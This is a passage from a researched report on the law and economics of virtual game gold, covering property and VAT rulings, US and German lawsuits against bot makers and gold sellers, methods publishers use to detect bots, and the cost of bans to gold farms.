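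Gamito also criticises the court for supporting its conclusion with the game's terms, under which the gold does not belong to the players. VAT normally depends on whether someone supplied something for payment, and who owned it hardly matters. If ownership terms count, operators can affect how other people's sales are taxed by how they write their contracts. Gamito thinks the real difference from Bitcoin is that unrelated merchants can accept Bitcoin, while gold works only inside one company's game.

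The law firm Wiggin's *From loot to litigation* (2026) argues that the English and EU rulings both move towards treating tradeable digital assets as property that people can steal and a supply that governments can tax. The rulings agree that gold has economic value, but they agree less on ownership, because the English judges treated Jagex's terms as irrelevant and the EU judges used them as supporting evidence. The combination is bad for gold sellers, who owe tax like any other shop on goods that the publisher can delete without compensation.

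Under a 2021 German ruling on Second Life, as Gamito describes it, renting out virtual land for the in-world currency, Linden Dollars, was outside VAT, but changing Linden Dollars into real money was an economic activity. Consumer groups and regulators regard currency that players buy with real money as a digital representation of value, which would trigger consumer rights each time a player spends it. Publishers dispute this. Harbottle & Lewis' *Runescape gold not recognised as currency according to top EU Court* (2026) argues that the EU court's VAT ruling helps the industry's case that currency is just game content, but accepts that the court did not decide any question of consumer law.

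### What the publisher can still do

Under *Lakeman*, a player has no claim against Jagex to the gold. The prosecution argued that players had an implied contractual right to keep using what was in their accounts. The Court of Appeal rejected this because the licence was revocable and the terms expressly let Jagex cap, withdraw or delete gold.

One of the court's comparisons describes the player's position well. A person who hires a car on terms that let the owner end the hire at any time has exclusive use of it until the owner does so, and anyone else who drives it away without permission is a thief. When the owner ends the hire, the hirer has to return the car.

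A publisher that deletes gold would not normally be committing theft either, since theft requires dishonesty. A company that removes a rule-breaker's gold under terms the player accepted can easily defend itself against that accusation. A publisher that banned honest players on a pretext to resell their gold would be harder to defend, but none of these cases involved that.

Civil courts in England may still decide that game gold is property. Lewis Silkin's *Pixel plunder* (2026) notes that the judges' remarks on the civil tests point that way. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 removed one obstacle by providing that a thing can be property even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim such as a debt, the two traditional categories. The Act does not say which digital things qualify. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform and drafted the Act, had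 written that in-game purchases were very unlikely to qualify, mainly because they exist only inside one company's system, but it left room for exceptions.

Even a civil ruling that players own their gold might not change much, because their ownership could be subject to the publisher's right to delete the gold. Mishcon de Reya's *Is virtual currency real property* finds no direct consequences from *Lakeman* for companies that run free-to-play games. In practice, *Lakeman* helps against hackers, dishonest staff and robbers, and it may help publishers as much as players, since the indictment named Jagex as the owner of the stolen gold.

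Players have better arguments against the publisher in contract and consumer law. The 2018 terms let Jagex close accounts or delete currency if, "acting reasonably", it believed a player had broken the rules. A player banned by mistake could argue that Jagex had not acted reasonably. Jagex also promised to try to give at least four weeks' notice before abolishing a currency, and accepted that its terms did not override consumers' statutory rights. *Bragg* shows that a court may refuse to enforce terms that are too one-sided.

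A gold farmer would struggle to make those arguments, because the terms forbid farming for sale. In court, the farmer is more likely to be the defendant in a publisher's suit over bots or sales. The terms matter just as much when an operator withholds earnings from an AI agent's account. The user may have a claim for payment if the contract promised it, even without owning the balance shown on the screen.

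## What could publishers win in court against bot makers and gold sellers?

A publisher can ban a gold farmer and delete the gold on its own, but it needs a court to stop a business outside the game, such as a bot maker or gold seller. Blizzard and Jagex fought most of the well-documented cases, and a World of Warcraft player brought one on behalf of other players.

| Defendant | What it sold | How the case ended | Money |
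|---|---|---|---|
| MDY Industries (2006–11) | Glider, a World of Warcraft bot | Appeals court upheld a ban on sales and sent one claim back for trial | $6.5m, overturned on appeal |
| Peons4Hire (2007–08) | Gold and power-levelling | Settlement with a permanent ban | None specified |
| IGE U.S. (2007–08) | Gold | Settlement with a five-year promise not to sell | None reported |
| Impulse Software (2010–12) | iBot, a RuneScape bot | Court order and an apology | At least six figures |
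| Ceiling Fan Software (2012–13) | Pocket Gnome, a World of Warcraft bot | Agreed judgment | $7m |
| Bossland (US suit, 2016–17) | Honorbuddy and other bots | Judgment after Bossland stopped defending itself | $8.7m |

Most of these defendants settled or did not appear in court, so judges seldom had to decide whether the publisher's legal argument was right. The main exception is the Glider case, which led to *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States.

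### Glider and Warden

Michael Donnelly, a programmer who played World of Warcraft, wrote a bot called Glider for his own use in March 2005. It controlled the mouse and keyboard so that a character kept killing monsters and collecting loot while the player was away. That summer he began selling it for $15 to $25 through his company, MDY Industries, having first read Blizzard's terms and concluded that they did not forbid bots.

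In September 2005 Blizzard launched Warden, which scanned the memory of a player's computer before letting it connect to the game. Warden also checked during play for code from known bots, and disconnected the player if it found any. Blizzard immediately banned most Glider users. MDY then changed Glider so that it loaded only after the initial scan, and sold extra protection from detection for $5 a month. Donnelly explained in an email that November that Blizzard had limited staff for detection and could not risk banning innocent customers, so MDY would make it "bad business" to keep trying to detect Glider. By September 2008 MDY had sold 120,000 licences and taken in $3.5 million.

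Blizzard said it had received 465,000 complaints about bots between December 2004 and March 2008 and spent $940,000 a year responding to them. Only several thousand named Glider, though both sides accepted that it was the main bot in the game. In October 2006 Blizzard's lawyer went to Donnelly's home and threatened to sue unless MDY stopped selling Glider and handed over its profits. MDY sued first, asking a federal court in Arizona to declare Glider lawful, and Blizzard countersued. The court mostly sided with Blizzard. In April 2009 it entered a $6.5 million judgment and barred MDY from distributing Glider. Both sides appealed.

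### A condition or a promise

Blizzard's copyright claim relied on the fact that a computer copies World of Warcraft into its memory to run it. Only the copyright owner can make such copies or allow others to, and players had permission through their licence. Blizzard argued that the licence did not cover players who used bots. On that view, players made an illegal copy each time they used Glider, and MDY was liable for encouraging them.

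MDY replied that players owned their copies of the game, and US law lets the owner of a program make the copies needed to run it. The judges ruled that players did not own their copies, because Blizzard had kept legal title to the software and tightly restricted how players could use it or pass it on. The copyright claim therefore depended on what the licence allowed. The digital rights group EFF called the ruling on ownership another blow to users' rights.

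The court distinguished two kinds of licence term. A condition limits the permission itself, so a user who breaks it infringes copyright by copying without permission. A covenant is only a promise, so a user who breaks it has broken a contract but still has permission to copy. In an example the judges borrowed from an earlier case, someone has a licence to make one copy of a book and agrees not to read the last ten pages. Making a hundred copies infringes copyright, while reading the last ten pages only breaks the promise.

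The judges held that Blizzard's ban on bots was a promise, partly because the terms did not make the licence depend on obeying it. Under Delaware law, which governed the contract, courts read unclear terms as promises where they can. Blizzard could have solved the wording problem by rewriting its terms.

Rewriting the licence would not have met the court's other requirement. Breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the breach involves something that copyright law reserves to the owner, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. Glider did not copy or alter the game's software. The judges reasoned that, without this requirement, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement by making its absence a condition of the licence. They suggested a possible exception for users who do not pay.

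The distinction affects how much a publisher can recover. Damages for a broken contract generally cover only the publisher's loss. A player who used Glider to reach the top level a month early and then quit may have cost Blizzard a single $15 fee. Copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work without proof of loss, and it also applies to people who never accepted the contract.

### Getting past the detection software

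Blizzard did better with the anti-circumvention rule, section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bars tools that get past technical protections on copyrighted works. However, it lost on the part of the rule about measures that protect the owner's rights, such as the right to copy, because its licence already let players copy the program into memory and Warden did nothing to stop other copying.

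Under the part on access to a work, MDY was liable only for the live game. The game's code and its more than 400,000 separate images and sounds were on each player's hard drive, where anyone could open them without going through Warden. But the live game, in which players travel through the world and meet each other, was available only through Blizzard's servers, and Warden controlled who could stay connected. The court treated that live experience as a copyrighted work in its own right, and held MDY liable because it had marketed Glider as a way to avoid Warden. Warden's frequent failures were no defence, because the law requires only that a measure give some control over access.

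It also made no difference that Glider's users had infringed no copyright, because the Ninth Circuit held that Congress had created a separate right to control access. Another federal appeals court, the Federal Circuit, had decided otherwise in a case about universal remote controls for garage doors. It required a link between getting past an access control and infringing copyright, partly because it feared that companies would use section 1201 to shut out rival products. MDY would have won under that rule. The Ninth Circuit left the competition problem for a future case, since Blizzard was not trying to shut out a rival game.

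MDY was liable under section 1201 for helping players get past Warden. Automating play alone would not have made it liable. The version of Glider that Donnelly sold in the summer of 2005 could not have violated the section by bypassing Warden, because Warden did not yet exist. A publisher that wants to use section 1201 against a bot therefore has to have a technical barrier in place first.

### Interfering with someone else's contract

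Blizzard's third main claim was interference with contract, which covers an outsider who wrongly causes someone to break an agreement. The court found most of the claim beyond dispute. Blizzard had contracts with its players, MDY knew about them and deliberately helped players break them, and Blizzard had evidence of harm.

The judges sent the claim back for trial to decide whether MDY had acted improperly. Blizzard argued that Glider flooded the game's economy with resources and strained its servers. MDY had evidence that Glider helped people with limited motor skills and people who worked long hours. It could also point to the 2005 terms, which barred "cheats" and "unauthorized third-party software" but did not clearly cover bots. Blizzard explicitly banned bots only after Glider was on sale.

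The two sides had agreed that Blizzard would receive $6 million if either the copyright claim or the interference claim survived, according to the U.S. District Court's pre-appeal order in *MDY Industries, LLC v. Blizzard Entertainment, Inc. et al*. The Ninth Circuit upheld neither, so Blizzard was left with an order against MDY based on circumvention alone. The law firm Proskauer (2011) called the ruling largely favourable to Blizzard. That is fair for Glider, but Blizzard lost the claim that could have reached bots that had no detection software to evade.

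### Jagex and iBot

Jagex was less successful at first with similar claims. Two brothers in Florida, Eric and Mark Snellman, did business as Impulse Software and sold iBot, which played RuneScape from a script. Jagex sued in February 2010 and asked for an immediate order to stop sales. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused in *Jagex Limited v. Impulse Software* (2010).

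Jagex had registered US copyright in only 21 small pictures, such as an anvil icon, and not in the game software. For its circumvention claim, it could not name a technical barrier that iBot got past, because RuneScape was open to the public and had no equivalent of Blizzard's Warden. The trademark claim was probably moot because iBot's makers had already taken the game's name off their websites.

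The fourth claim used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. Amazon has since used it against the AI company Perplexity over Perplexity's shopping agent. Jagex argued that the brothers had exceeded their authorised access because the game's terms banned bots. The judge found that Jagex had not shown how the sellers, rather than the bot's users, had exceeded any access, and had not even alleged that the sellers had accepted the terms. Jagex had also known about the websites for two years before suing, which weakened its claim that the harm was urgent.

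Mass Law Blog's *Runescape Copyright and CFAA Case Fails at Preliminary Injunction Stage* (2010) noted that Jagex could still fix most of these problems, and Jagex did eventually win. The trade magazine MCV reported that a court order gave Jagex damages "in excess of six figures" and Impulse's websites and customer details, and banned the defendants from playing Jagex's games. *Jagex Ltd v. Impulse Software*, by Jagex's lawyers at Banner Witcoff, lists judgments on copyright, circumvention, trademark, computer fraud and interference. However, the order came with a long public apology from the defendants, so the parties probably agreed to it. It is therefore weak evidence that a judge would have accepted the claims he had doubted in 2010.

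### Bossland in three countries

Bossland, based in the German town of Zwickau, sold bots for Blizzard's games from 2010. Its best-known product was Honorbuddy, for World of Warcraft. Blizzard first sued in Germany in July 2011, and the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, eventually ruled against Bossland twice.

The October 2016 ruling dealt only with copyright. Kluwer Copyright Blog (2017) notes that the contract claims had gone to another court. Blizzard's licence for World of Warcraft barred commercial use, and according to The Nosy Gamer (2017), the court concluded that buying the game gave Bossland no right to use it for programming bots. Copyright worked better here than in the Glider case because the German judges considered copies made by the bot maker, while the Ninth Circuit had considered copies made by players, who had a licence to play.

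The ruling of January 2017 relied on unfair competition law. According to the European legal newsletter IRIS, the judges held that interfering with a competitor's product is unfair if it gets around a measure designed to prevent that interference. This rule resembles section 1201, but the publisher does not have to show that the measure protects a copyrighted work. However, the Bundesgerichtshof said in the headnote to its *World of Warcraft II* (2017) judgment that a business model defined by terms of service gets this protection only if those terms have become part of the company's contracts with its customers.

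Anderson reported on the gaming site TechRaptor that Bossland, after its defeat in Germany, was still selling Honorbuddy in other countries and had promised to keep developing it. Gamers Decide's *It's Time To Stop People Who Are Ruining World of Warcraft* reported that Bossland planned to move its operations out of Germany and cut its lifetime licences to two years.

Blizzard had meanwhile sued in California in July 2016. It accused Bossland of selling circumvention tools, copying and reverse engineering Blizzard's code, and interfering with its contracts. Bossland argued that a Californian court had no power over a German company. When that failed, it stopped taking part in the case. On 31 March 2017, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California awarded Blizzard $8,740,235.41 in *Blizzard Entertainment, Inc. v. Bossland GMBH*. Nearly all of it was for 42,818 violations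 of section 1201 at $200 each, the lowest rate the law allows, and the rest was legal fees and costs.

The judge said the damages were "not punitive in nature", probably because German courts do not enforce foreign punitive damages. Blizzard would have needed a German court's help to collect from Bossland's assets in Germany. The ban on sales applied only in the United States, and Bossland separately admitted in the British courts that selling its bots to UK residents was an infringement, according to Rock Paper Shotgun.

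### Two suits against gold sellers

In May 2007, Blizzard sued In Game Dollar, which sold gold and power-levelling as Peons4Hire and was notorious for advertising in World of Warcraft's chat. According to Virtually Blind (2008), a blog about the law of virtual worlds, Blizzard made six claims, including breach of the CFAA, interference with contract and trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's physical property, here Blizzard's computers). The two sides settled the following January. The settlement specified no damages but permanently barred the company from selling World of Warcraft gold or power-levelling, and its website went down. Because the two sides agreed the terms, the case did not establish that selling gold is unlawful in itself.

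Antonio Hernandez, a World of Warcraft player, sued the much larger IGE in the same month. He argued that anyone entering the game promised Blizzard not to farm gold or spam the chat, that IGE broke this promise, and that it existed to benefit other players. That would make Hernandez a third-party beneficiary, someone who can enforce a contract that others made partly for his benefit. The game designer Raph Koster objected that each player's agreement was with Blizzard alone. Koster (2007), in *Class action suit against IGE*, added that the claim for financial harm made little sense if gold had no real value, as Blizzard maintained.

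Hernandez hoped to represent up to 2 million American subscribers, according to Patent Arcade's *Case Analysis*. Damages of one month's fee for each would have come to $30 million, more than three months of IGE's reported revenue at its 2006 peak. But the judge had voiced concern about key parts of the claims, and he never decided whether Hernandez could represent the other players.

Hernandez's suit ended in August 2008 because it had the wrong defendant. IGE U.S. had sold its assets to Affinity Media six days before Hernandez filed, and the gold business had already gone to another company (Duranske, 2008, *Hernandez v. IGE Settles*). Hernandez had dropped IGE's Hong Kong company from the suit after failing to deliver the court papers within a 90-day extension. IGE U.S. promised not to sell World of Warcraft gold for five years, but gold stayed on sale at IGE.com.

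### What the suits achieved

Suits against bot makers usually took the product off the market. MDY could not sell Glider after 2009, Impulse gave up its websites, and Ceiling Fan accepted a $7 million judgment. In Blizzard Entertainment's *Stipulation for Entry of Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, Ceiling Fan also agreed not to publish its source code, because publication would have let others continue the bot. Bossland lasted longest but eventually discontinued Honorbuddy and several other bots. According to PCGamesN, it blamed six years of litigation.

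Detection also helped stop bots. Impulse admitted in its apology that it could not repair its bots after Jagex's anti-bot update. In 2015 Blizzard banned more than 100,000 World of Warcraft accounts, and Bossland shut down the system that let Honorbuddy run, according to PC Gamer's *World of Warcraft bot factory gives up after massive Blizzard banhammering*. Bossland later resumed selling the bot. The German site Mein-MMO's *WoW* report attributes the end of Bossland's bots for Blizzard's games to both ban waves and court defeats. The lawsuits seem to have mattered most because they made it expensive for bot makers to return after each ban.

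There is little sign that the trade shrank. Bossland entered the market in 2010, a year after the court stopped Glider, and the farmers who described their work in 2026 still complained about bots. No consistent series of market estimates covers these years, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. IGE did decline, but farms had already begun to bypass it.

### Why publishers sued the toolmakers

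One suit against a toolmaker could affect thousands of players. MDY had earned about $29 from each of its 120,000 licences, so its customers were not worth suing one by one. In the Bossland case, the court awarded $174,872 in lawyers' fees even though the defendant had stopped contesting the suit. At $200 a player, a publisher would need to win against nearly 900 players to recover that much.

Publishers also had stronger legal claims against toolmakers than against gold farmers. A farm that played by hand did not bypass detection software or copy anything without a licence, so the publisher could sue only for breach of contract and recover only the loss it could prove. Even if it won, it could not expect to collect much from a small farm in China, and banning the account cost far less than suing. Sellers who used no bots and sent no spam were also hard to sue successfully. Most of the harm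 Blizzard alleged against Peons4Hire came from its advertising.

In June 2011, Jagex filed a separate suit in California against players who used bots, even though they were paying customers. According to the Massachusetts judge's later order, *Jagex Limited v. Impulse Software* (2011), the Californian court let Jagex obtain the names, addresses and card numbers of bot buyers from PayPal, and Jagex warned the buyers to stop or face a ban or a lawsuit. Impulse said its business would fail and asked the Massachusetts judge to punish Jagex for getting around a confidentiality order. The judge refused because Jagex was entitled to sue its own customers.

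## Did detection and bans work?

Publishers sued only a handful of toolmakers. Against everyone else, they relied on finding and closing suspicious accounts, and they closed a great many. In *Thoughts on WoW Token in Wrath Classic*, a 2023 statement to players, Blizzard's developers reported closing 73,057 World of Warcraft accounts for exploitative behaviour in two weeks, and called the fight "an unwinnable war as long as there is money to be made". Publishers became fairly good at spotting bots, but a ban seldom cost a farm more than the account had already earned.

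### How publishers spot a bot

The oldest method is to look for known programs on the player's computer, as Blizzard's Warden does. A match is strong evidence, but the method misses any bot the publisher hasn't yet identified, and a bot maker can alter its bot to avoid a match, as Glider's maker did. Detection software can also slow the computer down or clash with antivirus programs.

For these reasons many publishers came to prefer studying the logs on their own servers, which record every kill, trade and message. The simplest way to use them is to count what each character does. In *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics* (2016), Kang, Jeong and colleagues did this with logs from NCSoft's game Aion. People almost never harvested more than 1,000 items in a day, while 60% of bots harvested more than 5,000. Some bots played for 24 hours without a break. Most bots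 that joined a group stayed for over four hours, although a group of people could normally finish a hard mission in two.

Another method measures repetition. Suppose a publisher counts a character's attacks, items collected and chat messages in each ten-minute period. A bot's counts might be (200, 40, 0) and then (198, 41, 0). A person's might be (200, 40, 2) and then (30, 5, 25), after stopping to talk to a friend. Cosine similarity, a standard way of comparing such lists, is 1 when two periods have the same mix of actions and 0 when they have nothing in common. Here it is almost exactly 1 for the bot and 0.78 for the person. *Understand Watchdogs* (Park, Park and Kim, 2020) reports that Lee and colleagues tried a version of this on three NCSoft games in 2016 and reached about 95% accuracy. The method needs a lot of data on each character, so it is slow to catch a new account.

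Publishers can also map who gives what to whom. When farming accounts hand their gold to merchants and bankers, the transfers form a pattern even if each character looks ordinary. In the Aion logs, bots traded with fewer partners than people did, but those partners were far more likely to trade with each other. Kang and colleagues found five characters that had received items by mail from bots more than 6,000 times. Finding such a character can expose the accounts that supply it, but mapping a whole game's trades takes a lot of computing, and publishers have to repeat it as the patterns change.

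Farmers adapted to all of these methods, mainly by making bots act more like people and changing how they moved gold.

### Three tests on Aion's logs

Kang and colleagues used 88 days of logs from spring 2010, covering 49,739 characters that had played for more than three hours. NCSoft had identified 7,702 of them as bots, and its staff had checked each one. The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on 62 measures of behaviour. They trained it on nine tenths of the characters, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until they had tested it on every tenth.

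The program's results matched NCSoft's ban list for 96.06% of characters, but a program that flagged nobody would have scored about 85%, because about 85% of the characters were people. Precision and recall are more useful measures. Of the characters the program flagged, 95.6% were on the ban list (precision). It caught 74.2% of the 7,702 listed bots (recall) and missed roughly 2,000.

Park, Lee and Kim (2019), in *Show Me Your Account*, looked only at wealth. They reasoned that a bot maker can change how a bot moves or chats, but a farm must still accumulate gold and transfer it. They fed nine measures, such as the cash a character carried and the value of its items, into a neural network designed to learn from sequences. Recall rose to 98%, and precision was 92%.

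However, the published figures are only consistent with each other if about half of the test cases were bots and the network flagged around 9% of the normal cases. At that error rate, if bots made up 15% of a game's characters, as in the 2016 study, about a third of those flagged would be innocent. The researchers considered the errors acceptable because they saw the method mainly as a way to list suspects for staff to check.

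The 2020 study by Park, Park and Kim looked at players wrongly flagged as bots. Their basic neural network mislabelled 881 people, many of them heavy players who collect items and experience at a rate close to a bot's. The researchers identified the measures behind the mistakes, used them to define a separate class of heavy users, and retrained the network. False accusations fell to 327, and accuracy rose from 90% to 96%. The gain might be smaller on data from other players, because the researchers defined the new class from the network's own errors.

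### Why a score against past bans can mislead

All three studies scored their programs against NCSoft's own decisions. A bot that NCSoft never caught is labelled as a person in the data, so a program that misses it is scored as correct and one that flags it is scored as making a false accusation. The scores therefore measure how well a program reproduces NCSoft's judgment, and are a poor measure of how well it finds the bots NCSoft missed.

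If NCSoft and the program had both missed another 2,000 bots in the 2016 study, the program would have caught about 5,700 of 9,700 bots, or 59%, but its published recall would still have been 74%. Kang and colleagues accepted that NCSoft's ban list was incomplete. They found that some characters the program had flagged but NCSoft had not banned behaved like harvesting bots, and they suspected that many more were bots awaiting a ban.

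The list can also label people as bots. NCSoft corrected its labels when players convinced the company that they were human. The 2016 and 2020 studies appear to use the same 88 days of logs, with nearly the same number of characters, but the later one has 6,213 bots instead of 7,702. Some of that gap may come from how the researchers prepared the data. If corrected labels explain most of it, nearly a fifth of the original "bots" were people.

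### How many innocent players get flagged

Even an accurate program flags many innocent players when bots are rare. In the 2016 study, the program wrongly flagged about 0.6% of the human players. The table applies the study's error rates to a game with a million characters. The 15% row is close to the share of bots in the Aion data, and the 2% row matches the share of EVE Online accounts that CCP banned in its 2009 operation.

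| Share of characters that are bots | Bots flagged | People flagged | People as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 111,300 | 5,300 | 5% |
| 2% | 14,800 | 6,100 | 29% |
| 1% | 7,400 | 6,200 | 45% |

The program is equally good in every row. The number of human players it flags hardly changes, but there are fewer bots to find, so a larger share of its flags are wrong. A successful campaign against bots therefore makes the next round of bans less reliable, unless the publisher requires stronger evidence.

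Human review removes many of these errors, but the number left is still large. If only 1% of the World of Warcraft closures Blizzard reported for two weeks in 2023 were mistakes, about 730 people wrongly lost their accounts, or about 19,000 a year at that pace.

A correct detection can also lead to the wrong punishment. In March 2025 the publisher of Lost Ark reviewed its recent bans and found that some players with clean records had used a forbidden program only to get through daily chores in the game. The detection software had correctly identified the program but could not tell whether the person using it was a gold farmer. Amazon Games' *Team Update* (2025) announced that the company would cut these players' permanent bans to 30 days.

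### What a ban costs a farm

A farm can live with bans as long as each account earns more before its ban than it costs to replace. Its profit on one account is

profit = r × (T − s − h) − k × T − C

where T is the number of days before the ban and r is the value of the gold the account earns per day. The account earns nothing during the first s days, while the farm builds up the character, and the farm loses the last h days of gold, which it has not yet moved when the ban comes. Running the account costs k per day, and C is the price of a new one.

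Suppose a bot earns $6 of gold a day and costs $2 a day to run. A new account costs $20 and earns nothing for its first three days, and each ban destroys one day's gold. If the publisher bans the account after 30 days, the farm has sold 26 days of gold for $156 and spent $80, for a profit of $76. The farm breaks even if the account lasts 11 days. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Measure | Change | Days needed to break even | Profit on the account |
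|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11 | $76 |
| Faster detection | Ban after 15 days instead of 30 | 11 | $16 |
| Higher level needed to earn | 10 days to get going instead of 3 | 21.5 | $34 |
| Identity or hardware checks | New account costs $60 instead of $20 | 21 | $36 |
| Holds on suspicious transfers | 7 days of gold lost instead of 1 | 20 | $40 |
| Lower income | Output or gold price falls by a third | 18 | $24 |

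None of these measures stops the farm on its own. Combining the higher level with the identity checks does, because an account then needs 31.5 days to break even and the farm loses $6 on each one. Faster bans also make every other measure more effective. The last row covers two different policies. A publisher can limit how much each account earns, or it can punish buyers so that fewer people want gold and the price falls.

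The number of bans is a poor measure of whether a farm is losing money, because in a free game an account may cost almost nothing and a farm can lose thousands of them without much harm. According to a notice kept by SteamDB (2022), the publisher of the free online game MIR4 banned 62,730 accounts on a single day in January 2022, bringing its total to more than 8.1 million, up from about 6.0 million seven weeks earlier. If the bans were putting farms out of business, the publisher would expect to run out of accounts to ban.

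### Blizzard's holds in World of Warcraft: Forever

In 2026 Blizzard put more pressure on buyers and on the movement of gold. Before the release of World of Warcraft: Forever, a new version of the game, its designer Josh Greenfield promised to punish gold buyers "very aggressively" and admitted that the company had been too lenient, according to CriticalPixel's *WoW Forever* (2026). Players were already buying gold in the beta, although none of it would carry over to the finished game. At the end of September Blizzard took about $200 worth of gold from a streamer it suspected, according to GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard is already cracking down on real-money trading in World of Warcraft*.

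On 14 October Blizzard announced the Temporary Economy Hold. An account suspected of sending or receiving bought gold cannot use trade, mail, guild banks or the auction house while staff investigate. Blizzard said it wanted to stop suspicious gold before it spreads, which means raising h in the formula above. The company expected the hold to affect few ordinary players but warned that there "may be false positives" while it adjusted the system, according to GamesRadar+'s *World of Warcraft* report.

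A mistaken hold is much less serious than a mistaken ban, because the player loses the use of the game's economy for a while rather than losing the character. Blizzard can therefore act on weaker evidence and act sooner, while the gold is still in the account, but it will hold more innocent people than it would ever have banned.

The best-known punishments so far, in November, were for exploiting a loot bug in the Blackmaw Hold dungeon that let players earn more than 100 gold an hour. A couple of hundred people exploited it. Blizzard fixed the bug, locked their accounts, began removing the gold and punished the worst offenders, according to GamesRadar+'s *Blizzard swings ban hammer at World of Warcraft*. Out of Games' *WoW Forever Economy Update* described the locks as economy locks, so the case shows that Blizzard can freeze gold before it spreads. It doesn't show that the locks work against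 gold sellers, who take more care to stay hidden than players repeating one dungeon.

### NCSoft's bans in AION 2

NCSoft released AION 2, a free successor to the game in the studies above, worldwide in October 2026 and announced its first account restrictions within a week. They covered bots, organised farming, real-money trading and abnormal trades. The company promised that long sessions of ordinary play would not lead to restrictions, locked some accounts only because they might have been hacked, and offered to review appeals individually, according to GamerHeadlines' *AION 2 Account Restrictions For Botting And RMT* (2026).

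NCSoft had issued 16 such notices covering 162,393 restrictions by 23 November, according to 2game.info's *AION 2のRMT処分に通貨の回収を追加へ 足りなければ残高マイナスも* (2026). The total may count the same account twice or include restrictions that NCSoft later lifted, and it does not separate gold buyers from bots. The Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *게임 흥행에 몰려드는 '작업장'···게임업계, 수만개 계정 무더기 제재*, put the October figure at about 75,000. If the two counts cover the same notices, NCSoft restricted around 3,700 accounts a day both before and after the end of October, so the farms were evidently still opening accounts.

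The company also made new accounts less useful. From 28 October a character had to reach level 45 before it could gather materials, and gathering was limited to 1,000 per server each day, according to Output Lag's *Aion 2 raises gathering to level 45 and caps it per server* (2026). People almost never exceeded that number in the 2010 Aion logs. A bot that had been gathering 5,000 a day would lose four fifths of its output. In the example above it would earn $1.20 a day, which is less than it costs to run. The change also annoyed honest players who gathered with several characters. NCSoft had already introduced the same level requirement in its Asian version in January, along with hardware-based restrictions and blocks on some foreign VPN connections, according to NCSOFT (2026).

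From 18 December, NCSoft plans to deduct currency gained by breaking the rules, even if the player has already spent it. The character's balance can go below zero, and the player cannot trade or move to another server until new earnings clear the debt. This should work much better on buyers than on farms, because a buyer who has spent months on a character has a reason to clear the debt, while a farm can abandon the account and start again. Buyers otherwise face suspensions of 7, 30 and 90 days for a first, second and third offence, although NCSoft can permanently ban people who trade repeatedly for profit.

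In South Korea, NCSoft has also filed criminal complaints with the police against users of illegal AION 2 programs, five in December 2025 and seven more in January, according to Inven Global's *NCSOFT Moves Forward With Second Round of Legal Action*. A farm can't get around a criminal case by opening a new account, but twelve people is a very small number compared with tens of thousands of bans.

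### Did the bans shrink the trade?

There is very little data on what happened after ban waves. Publishers announce how many accounts they closed but rarely publish prices, the number of active bots or how many farmers came back. CCP's 2009 operation in EVE Online is the best-measured case, but CCP had no unaffected server to compare with.

The black-market price of gold would be a useful test of bans, because it should rise if bans remove a lot of supply and demand stays the same. Prices inside the game are harder to interpret, because bots can push them either way. Mein-MMO's *Aion 2 must completely change its currency* reports that players of the Asian version of AION 2 said bots kept driving prices up, although only paying subscribers could trade.

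Lineage Classic, NCSoft's re-release of its older game Lineage, offers a rough version of the black-market test. NCSoft acted against more than 1.5 million accounts in two weeks in early 2026, according to Inven Global's *NCSoft’s Lineage Classic Launches Clean Campaign, Sanctions 1.5 Million Accounts*. At $10 an account, that would have cost the farms $15 million, so they were almost certainly paying far less. They kept costs down by opening accounts with stolen personal details and getting their subscription fees refunded after detection, according to Inven Global's *Under Siege by Bot Farms*. The game's currency kept losing value against real money, which suggests that supply was still growing despite the bans, though some of the fall may have come from weaker demand as frustrated players left.

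In April NCSoft permanently banned another 150,000 accounts. It also made banned accounts harder to replace by checking players' real names and stopping people from creating characters on ten servers. Login queues on the busiest servers, which had run into the thousands, fell quickly, according to Inven Global's *Phased Introduction of Real-Name Authentication! Lineage Classic Strengthens Response to Abnormal Gameplay*. This was the clearest improvement after any of the 2026 bans, although the block on new characters may have contributed more than the bans did.

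The effect did not last. On 29 April, NCSoft extended its block on character creation to 27 servers, leaving only one open, because farms were still using new stolen identities to replace banned accounts, according to Inven Global's *Mul-ori' (Water Duck) Go Away! Lineage Classic Imposes Character Creation Limits*. The block also kept out new customers.

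## What happened when publishers restricted trade or sold currency themselves?

Players still want gold after publishers ban farmers' accounts, and farms can still deliver it, so some publishers made it harder to hand gold to another player or offered a legal way to buy it. Jagex tried both in RuneScape, and Blizzard opened and then closed an official market in Diablo III. Comparisons of conditions before and after these changes are rough, because most of the figures come from the publishers, who often changed several things at once.

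### RuneScape's limits on trade

Gold buyers pay outside the game, so inside it the seller hands over gold and gets nothing back. The blogger Tobold argued that a publisher could eradicate the trade by blocking such one-sided transfers. Koster replied in *Does trading suck?* that the publisher would also have to remove healing, grouping and every other way players help each other.

Jagex came close to testing Tobold's idea. In December 2007 it announced in *Trade and Drop Changes* that both sides of a trade would have to be worth about the same. No player could gain or lose more than 3,000 coins in 15 minutes through unequal trades, so a buyer would have needed about 83 hours to receive a million coins. Jagex applied the limit to new accounts at once, because most gold sellers were using new accounts to replace banned ones. It extended the limit to everyone else in January 2008.

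Jagex also closed the other routes it could find. Players could no longer see valuable items that someone else dropped, and a dead player's possessions stayed in a gravestone that others could not loot. This ended the old fights in the Wilderness, an area where players killed each other for the items they carried. Jagex listed ten popular activities that the changes affected, from holding a friend's belongings to throwing parties where the host scatters gifts, and offered a substitute for each. The number of activities affected supports Koster's point.

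Jagex soon loosened the limits. When they took effect for everyone, members got a margin of up to 30,000 coins, depending on how many quests they had completed, according to Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal*. Mod Mark's *Trade margin increase* later raised the maximum to 60,000. At that rate a buyer could receive a million coins in about four hours, although the seller's account would also have needed to have completed the quests.

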